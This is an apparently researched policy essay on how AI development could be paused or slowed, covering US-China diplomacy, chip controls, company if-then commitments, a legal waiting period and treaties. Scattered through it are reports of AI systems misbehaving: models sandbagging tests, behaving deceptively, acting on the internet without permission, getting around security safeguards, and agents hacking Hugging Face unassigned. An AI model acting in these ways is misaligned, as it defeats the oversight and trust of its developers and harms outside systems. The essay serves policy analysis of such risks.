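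Alerts about AI incidents could indirectly help bring about a pause by giving the less worried government evidence it trusts. That government is more likely to believe a rival that admits an embarrassing problem with its own models than one that tells it to slow down. But because these admissions are embarrassing, officials will be tempted to keep the most serious incidents secret.

### A verified slowdown

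Only a verified slowdown or pause would limit development itself, and neither government has proposed one. The two countries would have to agree on what to restrict, let inspectors check compliance, and decide how to respond to violations. Researchers have outlined such agreements, including in the Plan A scenario and several draft treaties. Chinese and American specialists have also begun studying verification together.

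Official diplomacy has moved slowly. Six months passed between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, long enough for AI time horizons to grow about threefold at the rate METR estimates. In that time, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an alert channel with no published rules.

Modest talks may never develop into a slowdown. The 2024 dialogue lapsed after the Geneva meeting, and Trump and Xi had to agree to start again two years later. But the current talks could shorten a later negotiation if officials used them to compare tests and agree on definitions. Discussing how each country measures dangerous abilities would be particularly useful, because negotiators can't set a limit without a shared way to measure what it restricts.

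### Whether China would ever agree

The United States has not offered China a mutual limit on AI development, so nobody has tested whether China would accept one. Americans who oppose a pause often say it never would. They have some reason for doubt, since China objects to falling behind, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, although this required little of either.

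Chinese leaders publicly sound more willing to accept restrictions than Trump does. That is weak evidence, because they can call for human control without giving anything up, especially when the United States has already ruled out strong rules. China could make its stated willingness more credible by offering to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, or by limiting its own largest training runs for a trial period. If the United States made a balanced offer and China refused even to discuss it, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

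A deal isn't necessarily easier to reach when China is further behind, even though China would gain more from it. The table above shows that with a large American lead, China would accept almost any share of the benefits rather than race. But the United States would then have the weakest incentive to stop and would demand the most in return. This complicates another common view, that the United States should seek a deal before losing its lead because China's incentive to agree is greatest while it is behind.

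China's incentive to agree to a pause also depends on whether its leaders expect the gap to narrow or widen. If they expect Chinese companies to catch up in a year or two, a pause would keep those companies in second place. If they think AI will soon improve itself, a gap of 90 days might become too large to close, and stopping the leader would be urgent. American officials who want a deal therefore have a reason to share evidence of recursive self-improvement with Beijing. But that evidence might also persuade Chinese leaders to race harder, particularly if they doubted that the United States would stop.

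Being behind may also make China more suspicious of verification. Inspectors would see how China trains good models with weaker chips. American companies would like to have that knowledge, and American officials could use it to design tighter export controls.

### Export controls as leverage

Those controls became stricter during the talks. The best American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's most advanced. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted access further, including to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

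The chip controls give Washington an advantage in the race but little leverage for a pause. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties encouraged countries to join because members were exempt. But China faces the chip controls whether or not it slows AI down. To gain leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax the controls in exchange for a verified pause, or credibly threaten to tighten them if China refused.

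Such an offer might appeal to Beijing less than Americans expect. Bessent said China had placed few orders for H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. More advanced chips would be more tempting, but in Gan's model, the more computing power a follower has accumulated, the faster it catches up once it starts cheating. Giving China better chips in return for pausing would therefore make a later violation more effective, unless the chips stayed in data centres that inspectors could monitor.

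Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety. He argues that safety research requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, so a government that does it as a reluctant concession will do it badly. He thinks American negotiators should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. His argument is persuasive for testing and research but less so for a pause, because a government doesn't have to care about safety to switch off chips, and inspectors can check whether it has done so.

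The governments may find it hard to keep AI separate from trade. China's commerce ministry said the September talks on AI took place within the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives officials regular chances to meet, but it also makes AI one more item to exchange for tariff cuts or rare earths.

Export controls have damaged trust but have not ended the talks. Xiao Qian says Washington increasingly frames its policies, including export controls, in terms of national security, and warns that treating technology this way deepens mistrust. Xi still met Trump three days after the November restrictions and called for more cooperation on AI safety. The controls could do more damage if the two countries began negotiating a pause. A full register of Chinese chips would help inspectors detect forbidden training, but it would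 also show Washington which chips had evaded its controls. China might refuse to provide one unless the United States promised not to use it for enforcement, and Beijing would have little reason to believe that promise.

The controls are likely to become less useful for bargaining as China's chip industry improves. They may speed up that improvement by giving Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market. A larger Chinese industry would also make a pause harder to verify, since inspectors could no longer track nearly all advanced chips from a few plants outside China. But if Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the controls will keep much of their value for longer than most proposed pauses would last.

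## Agreeing early to stop later: if-then commitments

Governments and companies that won't stop AI development today might still agree on what would make them stop. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action, such as halting training, if a specific sign of danger appears. Supporters hope that people who disagree about how close the danger is can settle the terms of a pause early, when promising one requires little sacrifice.

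### The four parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has a trigger, which is the observation or test result that brings it into force, and an action the party promises to take. It also needs a judge to decide whether the trigger has been met, and a penalty for a party that carries on regardless.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these commitments, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president.) The trigger is an AI model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer promises to deploy such a model only where a determined user couldn't get this advice out of it, and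 to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, because the test would involve releasing a weapon. They therefore start with tests that are easy to run, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably far from the capability that would trigger the commitment. If it does well, developers need a harder test, such as having volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

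Suppose, with invented figures, that 7 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model's help. That 14% rate is above the 10% line, but with so few volunteers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. An executive who wants to release the model could therefore dispute a cautious colleague's claim that the trigger has been reached. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the trigger. A company that had promised to act at 5% would have little room to argue that this result didn't require action.

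In most company commitments the judge is the company itself, and the main penalty is embarrassment.

### Why the idea is attractive

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can sign the same if-then commitment. Those who think the danger is decades away can expect to do little more than run tests, while those who think it is imminent can expect a stop soon. The anonymous lab researcher who argued for conditional pauses in the 2023 debate thought that most people could accept the principle of not building a very dangerous AI system, which would not require anyone to give up anything they were already doing.

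An if-then commitment seems to avoid both difficulties of a pause. The parties give up almost nothing by making the promise while few people see the danger, and they have already finished negotiating by the time a great deal of money and power is at stake.

The researcher's example was a test of whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer would have to stop if its model could do 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability, and could continue only after showing that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game.

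Companies supported the idea too. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones. The sixteen also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### Why the promise is hardest to keep when it matters

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the main weakness of such promises in 1977. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so the announcement doesn't deter them. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

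This problem is acute for AI triggers, because the ability that makes a model dangerous often makes it valuable too. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software is a threat to every bank, but a security company or an intelligence agency would pay for that same ability.

The earlier condition for defection can show this if we add a penalty, *F*. A company breaks its promise if

Δp × *V* > Δr × *L* + *F*

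The left side is still the expected gain from continuing, and Δr × *L* is the expected loss from the added risk of catastrophe. In this example, Δp stays at 0.2 and *L* at 1,000, and *F* is 15. Between signing and the trigger, the value of winning, *V*, rises from 100 to 300, and new evidence raises Δr from 1 percentage point to 4.

| | Gain from continuing | Expected loss from added risk | Penalty | Result |
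|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 20 | 10 | 15 | The company would stop |
| When the trigger fires | 60 | 40 | 15 | The company continues |

The company could have been sincere when it signed, but the prize has tripled since then and the penalty hasn't grown. If the evidence had raised Δr to 5 points, the company would have stopped. So a commitment can hold despite time inconsistency, depending partly on whether the will to stop grows with the evidence and partly on whether the penalty is large enough for the stakes when it is time to stop.

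Outsiders also learn very little from promises that are easy to make. A company that intends to stop and one that doesn't can both win goodwill by signing, and they may behave identically for several years.

### Missed, disputed and anticipated triggers

A test can miss a dangerous ability. Karnofsky notes that a model may show an ability only when people prompt it differently, train it further or give it better tools. He doubts that anyone can ever rule out a dangerous ability completely. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls "sandbagging" and lists among the abilities the company is still learning to measure.

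People can also get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises somebody might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done or nearly done those things, and development continued. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody made such a promise and a trigger chosen in 2020 could easily have been a bad one. But it shows how easily people can decide that a line was in the wrong place once they have reached it.

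A known trigger could speed up the race towards it. One reader of *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which proposes a conditional treaty, summarised the plan as racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. Companies that expected a halt would have good reason to borrow heavily, hire quickly and buy chips to be ahead when it came. They might also delay the test that could trigger the halt.

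### A trigger, a date or an immediate stop

Some supporters of a pause would rather avoid triggers. In an online debate in September 2026, one argued that pausing as soon as possible is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later and then finding exactly the right moment.

A critic replied that "as soon as possible" isn't precise enough. Even a willing company needs some time to stop all its training runs safely. Without a deadline, each company has an incentive to delay, and outsiders would struggle to tell which ones were acting in good faith. The critic proposed naming a date, such as the end of the month. Anthropic could offer to pause by that date if OpenAI promised the same. This is also an if-then commitment, but its trigger is a rival's promise, which is much easier to observe than a dangerous ability.

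A fixed date leaves little to interpret, but it doesn't adjust to how quickly AI improves. If companies agreed to stop in nine months, AI time horizons would grow almost sixfold before the date at METR's current doubling time. If progress became twice as fast, they would grow 32-fold. A good capability trigger would then make the stop come sooner. A promise could also take effect on a set date or when a test showed danger, whichever came first.

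An immediate stop doesn't rely on anyone having the willpower to stop later, but it needs the support that early pauses lack. Dickens, who prefers it, concedes that by the time politicians agree, "as soon as possible" may have become "at human level". For companies that could act within weeks, stopping on a near date seems the most practical of these options. Governments would need longer to agree on enforcement, so they have to decide in advance what happens if AI becomes dangerous before then.

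### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as AI capabilities increased, and committed the company to pause training or deployment if those safeguards weren't ready. It didn't require rivals to do the same.

The company revised the details several times. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level it originally had in mind didn't justify them. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a broader duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it put that standard into effect for a new model. The company gave a technical reason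 for each change, and some look sound. Still, a commitment doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can change it just before having to keep it.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delay development in two situations:

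- It has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model. The commitment lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic must then match their safety before continuing.

Neither covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. For this case, Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that companies might include an "escape clause" letting them abandon their promises if a careless rival was about to overtake them. Anthropic's new policy goes further. A company with an escape clause must still stop unless it can show that a rival makes stopping pointless, whereas Anthropic must stop only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which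 it admits it often won't have.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard a trigger can be to define. One way to cross it is if progress doubles from the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly responsible, and further acceleration is likely. In July, the company clarified that it wouldn't count a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate for Anthropic is roughly a doubling, with a range that includes values above and below the threshold. Crossing the threshold would mainly commit Anthropic to better security, monitoring and reporting, unless one of the two situations above also applied.

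People disagree about how firm the original promise was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, and quotes a board member's preference for flexibility over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself in this way, and says the company is responsible for that impression. One person in the discussion recalled Anthropic employees saying that it had on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's promises are worth anything.

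Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a lone pause might achieve little. But the company cited the same pressure that its promise was supposed to withstand, and it withdrew the promise before it ever had to stop. This is nearly a textbook case of time inconsistency, except that the company acted early and in public.

Anthropic has since stopped some work anyway. Around the start of September, it temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after AI agents in test environments acted on the internet without permission, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also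 paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

So Anthropic stopped more often after it dropped the promise than before. That suggests a company's judgment, and its fear of the next incident, can matter more than the text of its policy. But rivals can't rely on a stop that Anthropic may begin and end as it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is an if-then commitment without a test, an outside judge or a penalty.

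### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded each model's risk from "low" to "critical" in several areas. If a model was still critical after the company applied safeguards, OpenAI would not develop it further. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches "Critical" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change and remains more careful than the rival.

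OpenAI's 2026 model Astra tested this promise. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face hack, it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer.

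OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest.

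OpenAI partly kept its promise. It acted before it was sure the trigger had fired, which is the purpose of a buffer, and it delayed a valuable product. But it continued smaller-scale work throughout, and the longest reported delay was a matter of weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results, so we can't attribute the delay to the trigger alone.

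Many outsiders may have expected OpenAI's "critical" threshold to prevent a model's release. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described "critical" as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI's text did not quite say that, because it allowed for safeguards, and OpenAI went on to release Astra. A trigger that sounds like a commitment to stop can turn out to allow a company to continue with precautions.

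OpenAI also judged its own compliance. Under the 2025 framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra finding, though OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, with Astra close to the threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

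The new rules could be stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the burden of proof, since a developer that couldn't make the case for safety would have to stop even if no test had found a danger.

Google DeepMind made the loosest promise of the three. In its first framework, in 2024, the company said it would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. Because it could choose the second option, it never firmly promised to stop. In a February 2025 revision, it added that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

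| Company | First promise | Later text | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Dropped the unilateral promise, but later stopped some work voluntarily |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model that is still critical after safeguards | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, with some allowance for careless rivals | Partly kept it with Astra, and is rewriting the rules |
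| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold or take other measures | Adoption may depend on other developers | Made a loose promise conditional |

The frameworks have been better at producing safeguards than pauses. Anthropic strengthened its security and its defences against misuse partly because it had set itself a deadline, and OpenAI had a plan to follow when Astra's results came in. Both can count as successes for someone who wants safer products, but there is much less evidence that the frameworks lead to pauses of several months.

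### Putting the trigger into law

Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and hoped that regulation could follow once companies had worked out which commitments were practical. A law can stop a company from rewriting its own promise, and can impose a penalty large enough to deter violations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, does this only in part. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

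A stronger law would specify the trigger and halt training automatically. But legislators, like companies, can drop their own rule when it starts to hurt. In 2011, the US Congress set up automatic spending cuts to force itself to reach a budget deal. No deal came, and the cuts took effect in 2013, two months late. Congress then raised the spending caps four times by 2019. An automatic trigger can therefore cause a stop, since canceling it takes a majority, but the stop may not last as long as planned.

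A national law also does not bind foreign rivals. And the easiest triggers to write into law, such as the amount of computing power used in training, are only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

### Outside judges

An outside judge would make it harder for a company to interpret an ambiguous test in its own favour. Anthropic's policy now provides for external reviewers to see its risk reports almost unredacted and publish their disagreements. The company has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, but neither they nor the reviewers can order it to stop.

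*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty that would give this power to an international network of government AI safety institutes. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would similarly let the institutes decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. One reader objected that this leaves the crucial details for later. That would be a fair objection to a finished treaty, but negotiators might agree on who decides much sooner than on a threshold, and the institutes could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. Governments would still have to protect the institutes from political pressure and guarantee them access to unreleased models.

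### Shared triggers and verification

OpenAI proposed a different remedy on November 30, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would adopt common thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. If every leading lab stopped at the same threshold, none would fall behind the others by stopping. But OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

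Shared triggers work only if companies can see that their rivals are respecting them, so it would help to build verification beforehand. Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, which inspectors could supply. With that evidence, clauses that now give the company a reason to continue would sometimes require it to stop. But inspection can't make a company or state want to keep its promise, and it could reveal that a rival is closer than anyone thought.

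### Agreeing on how a pause ends

A party may be more willing to stop if it knows what would let it start again. An exit condition is an if-then commitment in reverse, in which the parties promise to relax the limits if they see specified evidence of safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for exit conditions in existing weapons and environmental agreements and found little to copy. These agreements mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave, and none defines success in enough detail to end the treaty.

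Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. A condition should be accurate, meaning that the parties meet it only when the risk has fallen. The parties should be able to verify it, and it should leave each country enough freedom to act. Ideally, it should also have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
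| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

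The most accurate condition, progress in safety and preparedness, is hard to define. Companies would try to pass whatever test the parties chose, whether or not AI was safer, while opponents of AI might try to stop anyone from passing. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause one, and a good record with limited models is weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

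Finke recommends starting with a cap on the computing power used in training and settling the exit conditions later. The ozone agreements did the reverse, starting with research and adding limits afterwards. A new organisation would have five years to propose the exit conditions. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. This is meant to let members respond before an outsider overtakes them. But four months is slightly longer than METR's current doubling time, so a member that had prepared secretly could use the notice period to get well ahead.

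The default outcome may matter more than the conditions. If the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, Finke would let them extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country that wanted to resume could then end the agreement by rejecting every proposal and refusing the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of countries might be enough to move to the next phase, which would stop a single holdout from deciding the matter. Alternatively, the cap could stay in force until the parties agreed to lift it. That would make the pause much harder to escape, but governments would probably hesitate longer before signing.

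## Which delays are achievable, from weeks to decades

If only some developers stop, a pause delays frontier AI until the nearest developer outside it catches up, so how long the delay can last depends on who has agreed to pause. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei thinks that American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually six to twelve months at most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper containing a draft treaty, estimates that the United States might gain around six months by pausing alone, and that the United States and China together might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

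| Who stops or slows down | Time before an outsider catches up | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | A few months at most | Halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Competition |
| The United States | About six months | A waiting period set by law | Trump's opposition |
| The United States and China | About two years | The deal in the Plan A scenario | Reaching a deal, then trusting each other to keep it |
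| Nearly every country | No limit while the agreement holds | A treaty against superintelligence | Lack of support now, cheating later |

### Weeks: one company on its own

OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 covered only reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said that tightening security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't bill customers for the increase.

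Anthropic didn't join the pause, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. About two weeks later, it also halted some reinforcement learning after incidents of its own. Each company seems to have stopped because of what its own models did, not because its rival had stopped.

OpenAI's second halt was shorter but broader. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model got around security safeguards and gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That doesn't include the time taken to decide. Under the August rules, staff had 30 minutes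 after an alert to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. Katja Grace expects early pauses to leave behind the means to stop again, and this is a small example. A company with such a system would find it hard to tell a government that a quick halt was impractical.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "substantial". For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a delay of that length would use up half the lead.

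Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading in a newly listed stock doesn't show that they welcomed it.

Public support hardly matters for delays this short, because the company's leaders have already seen the evidence and need nobody's consent. Competition is what limits them, and Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that they lose something by slowing down. Since August they have more or less taken turns to stop, which has probably reduced what each loses by halting. But neither has promised the other anything, and a halt of several months would be much riskier.

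### Months: a waiting period set by law

A slowdown has more industry support than any other plan. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for one. AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had assigned them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

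Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little useful to study. He believes that an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for safety research, but he overlooks that governments could have started tracking chips and training inspectors in 2023. That work takes years and doesn't require an advanced model.

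His September plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help because it is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
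3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to mandatory testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this waiting period on itself.

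A waiting period of this kind slows development proportionally more as AI research gets faster. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, and needs the newest model's help throughout. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 210. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, a 90-day wait would quadruple the cycle to 120 days. However fast AI research became, a developer could get through only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

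The wait therefore slows developers relatively little today, but would slow them a great deal if recursive self-improvement took off. It is much like an if-then commitment, except that its trigger, finishing a new model, is easier to observe than a dangerous ability. A developer could still get around the wait by improving models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger", and it could keep using the previous model while it waited. Someone would also have to check which model the researchers were using, which is one reason Amodei's plan depends on evaluators inside the companies.

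The waits are also short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even if each wait lasted 90 days and developers never made up the lost time, it would take four waits to add a year.

The heads of several rival companies backed the September call, and OpenAI has since gone somewhat further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes both government intervention and joint action by the leading companies, and promises detailed proposals on pacing. In a separate statement, OpenAI supports international standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits are more ambitious than a waiting period but harder to write into law, because there is no agreed way to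 measure the difference in capability.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He has a point about the fixed costs, since large companies can more easily afford evaluators and audits. But the waiting period in Anthropic's version would shrink the leader's lead, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier, and companies that were catching up wouldn't have to wait.

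### The White House accord

Trump's alternative is self-regulation. On September 29 he and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
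- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord creates no legal duties either, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, a company can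 fail to act on a danger even when its own staff notice it.

The accord could make a later slowdown easier to verify, because companies that already admit outside auditors have less reason to refuse government auditors. It could also make a law less likely, since legislators who oppose one can now say the industry has dealt with the problem.

A waiting period needs only one country's legislature, and lack of public support is a smaller obstacle to it than to a full pause because voters prefer safety rules to a ban. The immediate problem is Trump's veto, which Congress might avoid by offering him something he wants. The White House has tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and Democrats could accept a national law that overrides state laws if it included a waiting period. But Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which would rule out most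 of that bargain.

### Years: a deal first and a pause later

A delay of several years needs China's cooperation, and before long that of other countries too. The best-known plan of this length is the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act decisively. Instead, they make a deal and slow development, then pause it from 2035 to 2040, with AI at about the level of top human experts.

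Making the deal long before the pause has a political advantage. By 2035, inspectors would have had years of practice, and officials in both countries would know each other. The two countries also wouldn't have to build a monitoring system during a crisis, as they would in a sudden late pause. But AI as good as the best human experts would be worth far more than today's models, so a country that broke the deal would have more to gain.

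Ten years is also a long time for two rivals to keep an agreement. The deal would have an even chance of lasting that long if its risk of breakdown were about 0.6% a month, and about a 9% chance if the risk were 2% a month. The agreement in Gan's main example, which uses this group's figures for AI progress, became unstable after about a year and a half.

One reader interpreted the plan as assuming that the treaty would eventually collapse. On this reading, the plan aims to slow AI only as far as this helps alignment research, the work of making AI behave as intended, to outpace general AI research. A collapse would then be less of a failure if it came late enough, but it would still leave both countries racing again, with much better chips than they have now.

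Another reader objected that the plan wouldn't do enough to stop researchers from finding and publishing a much more efficient way to train AI, which might make limits on large data centres ineffective. This reader wanted to punish researchers for sharing such advances, and to have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if governments were willing, but warned that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could therefore help governments enforce a long pause but make it more difficult to justify.

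One contributor to the scenario would rather restrict the chip supply and let research continue, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting supply would help with the problem Gan describes, that chips piling up during a pause make later cheating faster. But it would cost chipmakers and data-centre owners much more from the start.

The current talks between the two governments don't cover limits on AI development, so the obstacle for now is reaching a deal. If they reached one, keeping it would become the main difficulty as AI grew more valuable.

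### Decades: a treaty against superintelligence

The AI Futures Project also sketches a longer "Plan S", which aims to gain more than 25 years, and one author says it might be better than Plan A. The most detailed proposal for a delay on this scale is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would hold off superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades.

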